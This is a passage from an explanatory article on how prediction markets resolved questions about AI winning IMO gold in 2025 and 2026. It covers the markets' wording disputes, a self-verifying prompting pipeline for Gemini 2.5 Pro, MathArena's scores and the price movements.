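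On 1 July, two weeks before the exam, Manifold traders gave the strict question a 44% chance of resolving yes. The market on the 2021 bet stood at a similar level, 45% on 12 July, even though it relied on two men's judgment and the strict question had an explicit rule for nearly everything.

The difference in wording mattered more to Manifold itself. For a while, the site ran some markets with a second currency that users could redeem for cash prizes. It made a cash version of the market on the 2021 bet, then voided that version on 9 December 2024. When a user asked why, the site's account replied that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market" and that someone had converted the market in haste. The account said it hoped to make a more robust version.

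The play-money market kept the same criteria. It seems reasonable to treat play money and cash prizes differently, because if Yudkowsky and Christiano both stay silent, a trader who loses a cash prize has a much better reason to complain than one who loses some mana. Kalshi and Polymarket ended up depending on two competitions instead of two individuals, but the competitions had no reason to comment on the result.

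### Did Gemini 2.5 Pro get gold too?

Another Manifold question was about models that the public could already use. Its creator interpreted this loosely, requiring only that some people outside the company had run the model before the exam. Early access like that given to o3-mini's outside safety testers would have been enough, but AlphaProof would not have qualified because only Google had used it.

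On 29 July 2025 the creator called the answer "a clear NO" and settled the question, citing tests by MathArena. A trader then asked about a new paper. In it, two researchers had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model released before the contest, to solve five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

The current version of the paper is Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The authors didn't train a new model. They wrote a program that calls an existing one repeatedly:

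1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions stress rigour and tell it to admit when it has only a partial result.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as a strict olympiad grader, lists every error and every gap in the argument.
4. In an optional step, the model goes back over this list and removes complaints that are wrong.
5. The model revises the solution, and the program returns to step 3.

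The program accepts a proof only if it passes the model's own grading five times. If serious errors keep turning up, the program ends that attempt and the researchers restart the process.

Part of the benefit is that the model can reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning in one go, and it nearly always reached this limit on its first draft. Each further step has a new limit.

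The dispute was mainly about hints. In the first versions of the paper, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. The question's creator also objected on Manifold that they had sampled one solution 20 times. By then the official solutions were online, so a researcher could steer the model towards them without meaning to. As an extreme example, the creator said that a prompt containing all six solutions and an instruction to repeat them would get full marks.

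The complaint about repeated attempts is the weaker one. Christiano's conditions, for example, allowed many approaches within one attempt if the system chose its own answer, and here the program does the choosing. (His time limit is another matter, since the paper doesn't say how long the runs took.)

The hints are harder to defend. Huang and Yang argued that such general suggestions narrow the search without giving the model any real insight into the problem. But "use induction" is only a good hint if somebody knows that induction works. Without the two solutions that used hints, the model had three, worth 21 points, which was two above the bronze cutoff and 14 below gold.

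In a later version, Huang and Yang removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and still got solutions to both problems, though with more computing. This answers the charge about the hints quite well, but it doesn't rule out that they made other choices with the 2025 problems in mind. They say they had been using their grading prompt since well before the contest.

### MathArena's scores

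MathArena had tested the same model without such a program and got a very different result. In *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote 32 proofs for a problem, then judged them itself in a knockout tournament. The team repeated this to get four winning proofs per problem, and two human graders scored each one under a marking scheme designed to resemble the IMO's.

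| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

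Bronze required 19 points, so none of these models would have won a medal. (OpenAI released GPT-5 after the contest and the Manifold question's settlement.) The tournament had already helped the models. One grader who looked through some of the discarded proofs guessed that the models would have scored under 10% without it.

Among the first five problems, Gemini did worst on Problems 1 and 2, the two for which Huang and Yang had initially supplied hints. This makes it harder to treat the hints as minor.

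Still, the two results are compatible because they come from different ways of using the model. MathArena had it write 32 separate proofs and pick one, while Huang and Yang had it find and repair the mistakes in a single proof. Repairing one proof could easily produce a better answer than picking the best of 32 unrevised ones.

The best evidence for the program comes from MathArena itself, which ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. Huang and Yang had released the code before that contest, so they couldn't have fitted it to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the program, enough for third place among 434 people, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. This shows that the method works on new problems, but not that it would have earned gold at the IMO, where the model alone had scored only about 32%.

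The creator settled the question as no, but its literal wording supported yes more strongly than the creator acknowledged. It required only that members of the public could get gold-level solutions out of such a model once the problems were online. However, the creator had explained months earlier that the aim was to keep information about the exam from reaching the model, and the version of the paper available to traders at the time plainly failed that test because of its two hints. The creator had also promised to look for a consensus in complicated cases, and settling two weeks after the exam was rather early for that.

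The creator offered a way to be proved wrong. If the same prompting strategy, with the same models, got gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems, every "yes" bettor would get back twice what they would have won. Nobody seems to have published results from that test.

The same argument arose in a smaller market with a different rule. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required a model published before the contest, but explicitly allowed it to be tested on the problems afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been published in time, but the program around it was new, and the rules didn't cover that. One trader, who acknowledged having an interest in the outcome, argued that the new program should disqualify the result. The price was 6% in August 2025.

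By 2026 at least one question writer had dealt with this in advance. Under the rules of the Manifold market on a perfect score by an open model, the model had to be open-weight but the program around it didn't.

### Perfect scores and a falling price in 2026

Polymarket opened a new olympiad question on 12 November 2025, almost four months after the gold scores. It changed only the dates, keeping the old wording and the same two sources.

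Traders at first seem to have priced it on whether AI was good enough. Then several AI systems got perfect scores, and the price of "yes" collapsed.

| Date | Price of "yes" | Where the price appears |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | 78 cents | Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* |
| June 2026 | 82 cents | Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* |
| 29 July 2026 | 57 cents | Orrery's *The market moved* |
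| 23 August 2026 | 15 to 22 cents | Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* |

Someone who bought "yes" in June was right about the mathematics but had lost around three quarters of their money by late August. The 2025 market should have been a warning, since it had identical wording and "no" had reached 99.9 cents. Orrery, which tracks Polymarket prices, had also pointed out the ambiguity in April.

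The market was small, though. It had 99 traders by June and about $10,000 in trades by late August, roughly a hundredth of the 2025 total. Many of the June trades were for a few dollars, and one person bought "no" in most of them at 18 cents a share. With so little money involved, the 82% price may have reflected the views of a handful of people who hadn't looked up the sources.

The explanation on Polymarket's page in August was that no AI had formally entered the contest, but that reasoning would make a "yes" impossible in any year. The market's sources are a better reason for "no", because a closed model doesn't win the AIMO Prize with a score of 35 or even a perfect score.

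The market runs until 31 December 2026, and neither the Grand Challenge nor the AIMO Prize is known to have announced a winner. NVIDIA's open system is the most likely to lead to a yes resolution, but official IMO grading isn't enough by itself to win either competition.
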